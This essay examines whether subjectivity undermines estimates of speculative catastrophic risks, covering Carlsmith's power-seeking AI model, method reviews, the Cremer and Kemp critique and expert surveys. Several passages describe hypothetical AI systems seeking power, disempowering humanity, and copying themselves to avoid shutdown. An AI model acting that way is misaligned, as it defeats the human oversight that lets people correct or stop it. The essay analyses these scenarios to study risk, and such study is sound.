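# Does subjectivity in risk perception undermine research on speculative catastrophic risks?

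## What is a speculative catastrophic risk, and where does judgment enter its assessment?

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that does severe harm on a world scale, for example by killing a tenth of humanity. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Researchers in the small academic field of existential risk studies try to estimate how likely such events are and to work out how people might prevent them. Some of these risks are speculative, meaning that their assessment depends on mechanisms or technologies that nobody has yet observed to cause the harm in question. The most debated example is human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Critics, above all Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp in *Democratising Risk* (2021), argue that such assessments express the researchers'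 own preferences, biases and imagination. The usual reply is that all science involves personal judgment, which does not by itself discredit a result. Both sides use the word "subjective" loosely, although an assessment of catastrophic risk involves several kinds of judgment.

No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but we know how an impact could cause one. In 1908 an object exploded over Siberia and flattened trees across 2,000 square kilometres. *Near Earth Asteroids* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025) treats this as the largest recorded impact. The impact of an object about 10 kilometres wide is the most likely cause of the dinosaurs' extinction. By contrast, nobody has seen an AI system destroy a society or a species. Anyone assessing that risk has to suppose that engineers will build a certain kind of machine, that it will behave in a certain way, and that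 people will fail to stop it.

The difference is one of degree, because the effects of a very large impact on the climate and harvests are also partly speculative. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* that researchers have little data against which to check their models of global effects.

### Four meanings of "subjective"

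A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly someone believes an event will happen. The rival, frequentist account defines probability by how often an event occurs in repeated trials. A degree of belief need not be arbitrary. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, astronomers put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 1.3% on 29 January 2025, then raised it to as much as 3.1%, and had lowered it to 0.004% by 24 February. A 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon remained until NASA ruled it out with telescope observations from February 2026. The estimates changed because astronomers' knowledge of the asteroid's orbit improved, while the orbit itself stayed the same. Three computing centres independently checked the Earth figures.

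Value judgments, or views about what is good, bad or worth protecting, enter the assessment as soon as someone defines the catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows how hard it is to write a definition without them. Defining the catastrophe as the extinction of *Homo sapiens* includes the heat death of the universe, which nobody can avoid, and the gradual evolution of humans into another species, which need not be bad. It also excludes a permanent worldwide tyranny. Defining it as a loss of value or potential avoids these problems but requires a view of what makes the future valuable. Early extinction is an enormous loss on a "totalist" view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but this is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which consider what is good or bad for particular people. Cremer and Kemp object that defining the risk by loss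 of value ties the field to one group's values.

A bias is an error that consistently goes in one direction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a friend asked for the chance of a caldera-forming eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes and says 5% to sound humble. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Anyone who says 5% whenever they know little about a risk will overestimate nearly every rare event.

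"Subjective" can also refer to a discretionary choice among defensible methods. Nugent and colleagues estimated how many asteroids wider than 140 metres exist, which required knowing the share that surveys had already found. Published estimates of that share were roughly 38%, 47% and 55%, and the team used an average of 46%. Another team could have used only the newest study without making a mistake.

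People who call a risk estimate subjective may have any of these in mind. Only bias is an error by definition.

### Three routes to a probability

How much judgment enters an assessment depends on how the assessor arrives at a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) distinguish three ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic. One is to count how often the event has happened in a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as motor insurers do with accidents among similar drivers. Another is to calculate the probability from a trusted model of the process, as one can for a throw of dice. If neither is possible, a forecaster can offer a personal judgment.

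For asteroids, frequencies and models work together. Nugent and colleagues drew 5 million simulated objects from a population model that rests on telescope surveys, and calculated the path of each over 150 years. Three hit the Earth. The yearly chance per object is therefore

3 ÷ (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 in a billion,

and multiplying by an estimated 22,800 real objects of that size gives about 9 impacts per 100,000 years. One simulated hit fewer would have given 6, one more would have given 12. The eight estimates they compare, the earliest from 1941, run from 1 to 50 per 100,000 years, and five of the eight lie between 4 and 10. For the largest bodies, astronomers have come close to a full count: NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 wider than a kilometre, with an estimated 50 left to find.

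Estimates based on past frequencies can be unreliable without a trusted model. titotal takes a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular curve, and extends the curve to the whole human population. The result is a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The trend holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the extension runs ten million times further. A slight bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller. Asteroid researchers also extrapolate from small events to large ones, but they can check their estimates against orbital mechanics and a telescope count of asteroids.

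Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a relevant reference class nor a usable theory for estimating the probability of AI-caused extinction. They consider several candidate reference classes, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and find that none bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters have tried to infer how much computing power human-level AI would need from guesses about the human brain, but even a correct figure would have no bearing on whether people could control such AI. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting estimates as guesses.

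They slightly overstate the contrast with asteroids. They acknowledge that no reference class is ever clearly the correct one and that analysts choose one by intuition. Estimating existential risk from asteroids also requires personal judgment. The probability of an existential catastrophe is the probability of the initial event multiplied by the probability that the resulting harm passes the chosen threshold, and astronomy provides only the first. As titotal observes, nobody can reliably estimate from data whether people would manage to deflect a very large asteroid.

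### One assessment, step by step

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a good example because its reasoning is explicit. Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, first chose an outcome to assess, an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which AI systems gain power against their makers' intentions and permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. This definition is a value judgment, and he invites readers to substitute their own. The date is also a choice, which he made partly because many of his readers could expect to live until then.

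Next he chose which scenarios to consider. He left out catastrophes that people cause using AI and those that AI causes without seeking power, so his figure understates the total risk from AI even if every number in it is right. He then built the model, a chain of six claims, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims |
|---|---|
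| Highly capable AI that plans and understands power becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| Strong incentives exist to build it | 80% |
| Versions that would not seek power are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
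| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%. The first, 65%, comes mainly from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on colleagues' investigations and expert opinion. The last, 95%, is largely a value judgment expressed as a probability, because it depends on how good a future under such systems would be.

He also uses judgment in weighing the result. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not quite fit the chain. With low and high inputs, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He warns that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it. By May 2022 he had raised the estimate to more than 10%. The changes of mood are noise, the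 selection of people he talks to is a possible source of bias, and the six-part chain is a choice of method.

### How small disagreements multiply

The width of that range owes much to multiplication. Suppose that a catastrophe requires six steps, and that two researchers differ by a factor of two on each. One gives every step a probability of 0.8, the other 0.4:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26  
0.4⁶ ≈ 0.004

The more worried researcher reports 26% and the less worried one 0.4%. Their estimates differ by a factor of two at each of six steps, which multiplies to a 64-fold gap (2⁶ = 64), although neither researcher need seem unreasonable at any single step.

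The gap grows so large because the same researcher gives the higher estimate at every step. If a coin toss decided whose estimate was higher each time, the typical gap would be about 2 to the power √6, or between fivefold and sixfold. A consistent leaning, such as general optimism about human institutions, therefore distorts the final figure far more than random errors of the same size.

The number of steps also matters. With three steps instead of six, the same two researchers would report 51% and 6.4%, only an eightfold gap. Carlsmith suspects that people are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, in which case splitting an argument into more claims lowers the result. As a check, he recast his argument as three claims, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits he had grown used to thinking in six.

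Forecasters can also go wrong by treating dependent steps as independent. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had even odds of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination. One such result doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but Silver later accepted that his reasoning was wrong. titotal thinks he most likely failed to allow for correlation between the stages, since a candidate who gets through the early ones can probably get through the later ones. Guessing the overall probability directly doesn't solve this problem, because the outcome still depends on the same steps, which the forecaster has left unexamined.

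### The methods behind published estimates

Few published estimates set out their components as Carlsmith's does. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) found that no estimate of human extinction risk available at the time used a rigorous and suitable method. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They compared ten methods, including two not yet applied to existential risk, on four criteria: rigour in using scarce evidence, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. Their ratings are informal and so also depend on judgment.

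| Method | What the assessor does | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons abstractly, for instance from humanity's place in its own history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Projects past frequencies or multiplies a short chain of events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Maps the combinations of failures that lead to disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
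| Bayesian networks | Does the same while allowing for dependence between events | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | Reworks existing models of climate, pandemics or asteroids | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Gives a personal estimate | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Pools many people's estimates | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
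| Weighted aggregation | Pools them but gives some people more weight, for instance for past accuracy | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Trains experts or has them exchange reasons and revise | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Lets people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Of the 66 sources in the review, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. The other sources also involved judgment, and Beard and colleagues conclude that a clear method does not make a result objective. Two assessments of the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic used the same toy model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but their results differed by more than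 seven orders of magnitude. An analyst of nuclear war openly chose his evidence to avoid appearing alarmist.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to Beard and colleagues in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He pointed out that the result depends on where the assessor sets the threshold of severity, which Beard and colleagues had put at the collapse of civilisation and others put at extinction. He also noticed that the methods rated well on rigour, uncertainty and utility were rated badly on accessibility, so better estimates take more work. The table shows this pattern, except for weighted aggregation, which is hard to apply and also scores poorly on the other criteria.

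The trade-off justifies only some of the practices that Beard and colleagues criticized. Explaining one's reasoning and stating one's uncertainty takes little effort, but they found that many researchers did neither, mainly for fear of looking mistaken or less credible. Baum doubted that every risk needs a number. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and decision-makers often care less about the final figure than about what they can learn from the analysis.

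## What does the critique of speculation and bias claim?

Carlsmith worried that he mostly talked to people who were already alarmed, and Beard and colleagues complained that many researchers did not explain their reasoning. Cremer and Kemp turn worries like these into an objection to how the whole field sets its priorities. They wrote as insiders, since in 2021 Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs they find in the field's best-known books: that enhanced, "posthuman" forms of life are worth exploring, that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, and that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future.

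### From missing evidence to personal judgment

The objection to speculation comes from a dispute about how to classify risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord separates direct existential risks from "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without causing it. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody understands societies or the Earth well enough to draw that line, since forecasters struggle to predict GDP even a year ahead. To call a hazard direct, a researcher has to describe a scenario in which it kills everyone. The scenarios about AI involved a system that nobody had built, and experts disagreed strongly about the danger. Cremer and Kemp conclude that a perception of risk that depends so heavily on speculation and unverified assumptions will "inevitably (to varying degrees) be an expression of researchers' personal preferences, biases ...".

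*Democratising Risk* reappeared as a book chapter in 2024. The sentence is unchanged, and the surrounding section has only light edits, such as a reworded definition of "existential ethics", the study of which forms of society are good.

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. To rank a hazard as a threat to humanity's existence, a researcher needs an account of how it could cause extinction or ruin the future, how likely that is, and what would count as ruin.
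2. For a technology that does not yet exist, observation settles little of this.
3. The researcher fills the gap with assumptions that nobody has verified.
4. Which assumptions a researcher makes depends on what that person can imagine, what they want and which errors they are prone to.
5. The ranking therefore partly reflects the researcher, and does so more when evidence settles less.
6. Shared resources, such as research funding and public attention, should follow a ranking that other people can check and reproduce.
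7. The field therefore needs a way of setting priorities that relies more on evidence and gives similar results in different hands.

The critique most needs to support its step from saying that assumptions are unverified to saying that they are personal. An unverified assumption can still rest on theory or on similar cases. For example, an engineer can work out what load would break a bridge that has never failed. Cremer and Kemp do not show that every assumption about AI lacks such support. They cite the disagreement among experts, which is good evidence that the known facts do not settle the matter. It is weaker evidence that temperament settles it, because people also disagree when they have different information or trust different theories.

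The phrase "to varying degrees" also makes the claim broad. It covers an estimate based mostly on evidence and slightly influenced by its author's optimism, as well as one that is entirely invented. Cremer and Kemp do not try to measure how much of an estimate comes from the researcher.

Preferences affect a risk estimate by helping to determine what counts as a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose papers did most to found the field, originally defined existential catastrophe so that a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress would count, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Someone who would welcome that future will arrive at a lower total risk from the same forecast of events. Biases distort the forecast itself. Imagination determines which scenarios a researcher considers at all, so a poor imagination can lower an estimate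 as easily as a vivid one can raise it. The sentence therefore doesn't imply that researchers overestimate the danger.

### Four separate claims

The argument makes four claims, and a reader can accept some without accepting the rest. One is the psychological claim that risk estimates reflect the people who make them. If it is true, people with the same evidence but different values or temperaments should give different estimates, and they should differ more about AI than about asteroids.

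Cremer and Kemp also suggest that researchers prioritize speculative risks because they can tell a seemingly more complete story about them and cannot yet rule out the imagined mechanisms. This puts climate change at a disadvantage, because scientists have far more data on it than on AI, and those data limit the stories anyone can tell. Some authors have concluded, in work that was not peer reviewed, that climate change is not an existential risk.

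Some of this difference is legitimate. If evidence excludes the worst outcomes of climate change but not the worst outcomes of AI, a careful person has a reason to worry more about AI. The charge is correct only if researchers give untested mechanisms more probability than the arguments for them warrant, and Cremer and Kemp do not measure this. They do count grants, and by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of it on existential risk, and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. These sums are equally consistent with a good story attracting money and with a considered belief that AI is more dangerous.

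Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much each process adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state of the world. For example, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet does not appear to be a direct threat on a global scale. But if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption then stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had masked would arrive quickly, probably with catastrophic effects. A researcher who works through a list of separate hazards would miss this. But tracing such combinations also requires speculation, because each added link needs its own assumptions. Cremer and Kemp's approach might spread speculation more evenly among the risks without reducing it.

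Cremer and Kemp also argue that the people who judge these risks are an unrepresentative group. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors supply much of its money. Its founding moral views are also uncommon. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judges acts by their results, and total utilitarians are a small part of that family. Their evidence about transhumanists is a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of them men. Those members did not necessarily estimate risks, so the survey is only indirect evidence about the people who do.

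Cremer and Kemp accept that a rare view can be right. They worry about a narrow group because its choices affect everyone, and because theoretical models suggest that varied groups solve problems more accurately than uniform ones. Neither reason has much to do with speculation. A narrow group can also misjudge a well-measured risk, and even making it fully representative would not remove the need to imagine how an unbuilt machine would behave.

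The critique separately demands a replicable procedure. Researchers who define an existential risk as a threat to humanity's potential leave open how much potential people must lose, how permanent the loss must be, and how probable it must be before the risk counts. Two teams can make these choices differently and produce different rankings without either making a mistake. Whether a ranking seems reasonable then depends on whether the reader shares the team's assumptions. A replicable method would reduce this dependence, but it could still give the wrong answer. For example, ranking hazards by how many people they killed in the past century is replicable, but it gives every new technology a score of zero, however dangerous the technology may be.

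### Ord's ranking of AI

Cremer and Kemp's main example is Ord's assessment in *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six and considers AI the largest contributor. His best guess for natural hazards is no more than about 0.05% per century, less than a three-hundredth of the total, so nearly all of the risk he estimates comes from dangers that people create.

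Cremer and Kemp write that Ord's figure for AI relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers, and they doubt that such a survey can establish whether AI is an existential risk. Ord gave his numbers mainly to communicate, but lay readers tend to see numbers as a sign of scientific credibility, and it is unclear how anyone could check whether his are accurate. Journalists repeatedly reported his one-in-six figure as the chance of extinction, although it also covers unrecovered collapse and permanent dystopia. Ord acknowledged that the evidence was weak, calling the argument about AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book" in a passage that Cremer and Kemp quote in a note.

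Cremer and Kemp are also suspicious of Ord's advice. He recommends research into making advanced AI safe, rather than a delay or halt in its development. They infer that he either assumes the technology is inevitable or implicitly wants people to build it, and they add that the field seems more willing to restrict dangerous biology than AI.

The example shows that a famous number can rest largely on opinion and be hard for outsiders to check. It is less convincing as a case of preferences inflating an estimate, because a person who longs for advanced AI has a motive to play down its dangers, yet Ord ranks it as the greatest danger. His hopes for technology might still explain why he focused on AI, or why he would rather make it safe than stop it. But his probability estimate could be sound even if his choice of topic and his advice were biased.

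### Reform or abandonment

Cremer and Kemp concede that risk analysis "will always be at least partly subjective and value-laden", and that speculation "will always be a part of assessing unseen risks". Both concessions remain in the 2024 version. They believe researchers can make the work more objective, for instance by stating their assumptions openly. They say they do not want people to stop studying hazards, and they open the 2021 abstract by calling the study of global catastrophes vital.

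These concessions limit what the argument can establish. If all risk analysis is partly subjective, subjectivity alone cannot be a reason to reject an assessment, or people would have to reject assessments of floods and medicines too. The remaining complaint is about how subjective an assessment is and whether that subjectivity is concealed. This weaker version supports reforming the research, because the more an assessment depends on speculation, the more it depends on the person speculating, and the more scrutiny it needs before others rely on it.

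A reader can also draw the much stronger conclusion that estimates of speculative risks are evidence about the researchers but not about the world, so research that rests on them is not worth doing. One commenter in the online discussion of the paper came close to this, criticizing probabilities that "thought leaders" assert "with no methodology and no justification". But the commenter objected to using the numbers in calculations and policy documents, and did not ask anyone to stop studying the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also draw a narrower conclusion, rejecting the probabilities as a guide to policy.

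The strong version requires the premise that no change of method could make the estimates depend more on evidence, which Cremer and Kemp reject. It also applies to the confident belief that AI will never threaten humanity. That belief is another speculation about unbuilt machines, so by the same reasoning it expresses the preferences and biases of whoever holds it. Someone who discards all such judgments has no grounds for treating the risk as small. Cremer and Kemp make a judgment of this kind themselves when they describe developing advanced AI as "a particularly existentially risky course of action".

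They come closest to the strong version when they discuss very small probabilities, suggesting that the field might adopt a threshold or a plausibility test to keep money and attention away from highly improbable or fictional events. They do not say whether extinction through AI would pass. Elsewhere they call a pathway plausible if it is consistent with background knowledge, and extinction through AI could probably meet that lenient standard. A test that required observed cases would exclude it and every other unprecedented danger.

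### The reception on the Effective Altruism Forum

Cremer announced the paper in a post, also titled *Democratising Risk*, on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors fund much of the field. She wrote that the text was version 28, that 20 or more people had reviewed it, and that some of them had tried to prevent its publication for fear of offending funders. Much of the discussion was about this claim. Several grantmakers replied that they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and the philosopher William MacAskill offered to help fund more of it. One commenter initially doubted the story but, after a call with Cremer, accepted that people had discouraged publication because of funding. If similar fears kept researchers from publishing unwelcome estimates, the published figures would be skewed in one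 direction. The episode is evidence of pressure on critics, but nobody in the thread showed that such pressure had affected an estimate.

Cremer asked readers to judge the arguments without regard to who had made them. This is compatible with Cremer's view that risk estimates reflect the people who make them. Readers can check an argument if its premises are stated, but when given only a number, they can assess little besides the person who supplied it.

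In one of the most popular replies, a user called Rubi wrote that the paper covered too much and often made claims without arguing for them. The authors answered that they had meant it as a list of unsolved problems, similar to a research agenda. Few people discussed the passage on speculation, but one commenter on the subject wrote that "speculativeness" is "a property of the map, not the territory". The word describes how little we know about a danger, and a poorly understood danger can be as deadly as a well-understood one. The commenter wanted people to decide how to allocate resources by debating the substance of each risk.

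That is a good answer to anyone who treats "speculative" as a synonym for "unlikely". But a replicable procedure is still needed, because people can allocate resources only according to what they believe about the risks, and preferences and imagination influence debates about the substance of a risk.

Another commenter doubted that values matter as much as Cremer and Kemp suppose. The commenter thought people give different probabilities mainly because they expect the world to develop differently, and less because they define existential risk differently. The commenter also argued that more ordinary values would not necessarily lead to different priorities. Suppose someone wants 8 billion unenhanced humans to go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and values future generations at 1% of the present one. Those 100,000 years would still count as much as 1,000 years at full value, so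 for many practical purposes, the commenter argued, this person would make the same decisions as a techno-utopian. The example takes the probability of catastrophe as given, so it answers the charge about preferences but not the charges about bias and imagination.

One commenter also disputed Cremer and Kemp's reading of the field's motives. The commenter knew many people working on AI safety and biosecurity, and said these people would be delighted to learn that anyone could stop the development of powerful technologies. If so, advice like Ord's may come from pessimism about bans rather than a wish to see the technology built.

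In a discussion of the field's makeup, one participant asked whether many of the criticisms applied equally to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, whose authors are disproportionately white, highly educated Western men with stronger environmental views than the average voter. Others replied that the panel has hundreds of authors from around the world, works by consensus, and deals with narrower questions whose answers can be verified empirically. The participant then partly withdrew the comparison.

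Nobody in the thread answered the sentence about preferences, biases and imagination by saying that all science depends on personal judgment. Cremer and Kemp had already granted that risk analysis does. To use that reply against them, someone would have to show either that established sciences depend on judgment to a similar degree, or that the methods scientists use to correct one another's judgments also work for a catastrophe that has never happened.

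## Do estimates of catastrophe reflect who makes them?

If Cremer and Kemp's psychological claim is right, groups with different backgrounds should disagree, and debate should do little to bring them together. Both happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe short of extinction, Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives medians of 12% and 2.13% for the same groups. Participants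 could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds, even among the most active.

The AI experts' estimates differed more from one another than their median did from the superforecasters' median. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range, while the two groups' medians differed only eightfold.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. A general outlook would produce that pattern, unlike a hope or fear specific to AI. The gap between experts and superforecasters in percentage points was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war, but the ratios were almost equal. Experts gave extinction through nuclear war a median of 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and the corresponding ratio for AI was about eight. The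 similar ratios are evidence against the idea that personality affects AI estimates unusually strongly, but the evidence is weak because nobody has observed a nuclear war cause extinction either, so both estimates are speculative.

The comparison also mixes expertise with involvement in effective altruism. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more easily persuaded that the end is near, but nobody tested the participants' personalities. Some participants blamed the format for the lack of movement in the estimates, since they argued through written comments with mostly anonymous teammates and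 sometimes waited more than a week for a reply.

### Two camps that stayed apart

The Forecasting Research Institute removed some of those obstacles in a follow-up project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The eleven "concerned" participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the eleven "skeptics" were superforecasters. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, partly by video call. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

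The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

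The final gap is 167-fold, but it doesn't measure how far informed people disagree in general, because the organisers chose participants who disagreed. The project is more useful for its attempt to explain the disagreement. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause. The two sides also didn't mainly disagree about the next few years. The organisers asked them to look for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

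Over longer periods the two sides agreed much more. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. For a question that covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being, the median estimates were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. They disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

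The organisers attributed much of the disagreement to different starting points. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven others to extinction. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

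These starting points are subjective, but they are not preferences about how the future should go. Each side chose a different reference class, as people also do when making ordinary forecasts. Whether someone dreads superintelligence or longs for it does not determine whether they believe the world changes slowly. However, both groups named their own peers' future changes of mind as a highly informative crux, which suggests social influence. The organisers thought participants were more likely to treat such a change as a sign of new evidence than to simply conform, but could not separate the two explanations.

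### Who answers, and what they answer

The tournament sampled a few dozen AI experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a much larger survey from October 2023, in which 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues took part. Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% for AI advances causing this at any time, and also 5% for their causing it within 100 years. It was 10% when the question specified that people would be unable to control the AI.

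Critics suspected that worried people were more likely to reply to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the questions and declined to take part because many of them took a "doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's median estimate is too high.

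Grace answers this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey. About 15% of those contacted took part, which she considers normal or good for this kind of survey. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Most importantly, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. These people are unlikely to have replied out of concern about extinction, so an excess of activists does not explain the result. But their answers also weaken the 5% as a forecast, because people who have hardly considered a question have little basis for an estimate.

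*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey with an open question about the one thing that worried researchers most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the alignment or control of AI. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each drew between 9% and 11%. These results are compatible with Grace's survey, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, counting the 7,595 of 99,516 invited researchers who started the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. At either rate, self-selection could affect this survey more than Grace's.

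How alarming the figures from newer expert panels look depends on how catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in several rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if present practices continue. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a far worse event, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Their median estimate of the chance of such an event by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

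Different expectations about the pace of AI can therefore account for a fivefold difference, but not for a gap as wide as the one between the 2023 camps. The same panel's forecasts are also evidence against the idea that superforecasters are simply optimistic. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%.

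The highest estimates come from people at events about the danger. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the organisers of a February 2026 meeting of existential-risk researchers and leaders reported a median of 25% among 59 attendees, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Commenters objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from one intellectual circle, and the organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who were already convinced. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, before anyone had spoken.

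| Group | Outcome they judged | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | The same | 3% |
| Authors at leading AI venues, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, at any time | 5% |
| Attendees of an existential-risk summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a public event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI that develops unimpeded | 40–60% |

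Groups with more interest in the subject gave higher medians, but the outcomes they were asked about also become broader down the table. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and added that disempowerment need not make the future bad. AI also advanced considerably between the first surveys and the last. These figures don't show how much of the increase comes from the people surveyed and how much from the question or the date.

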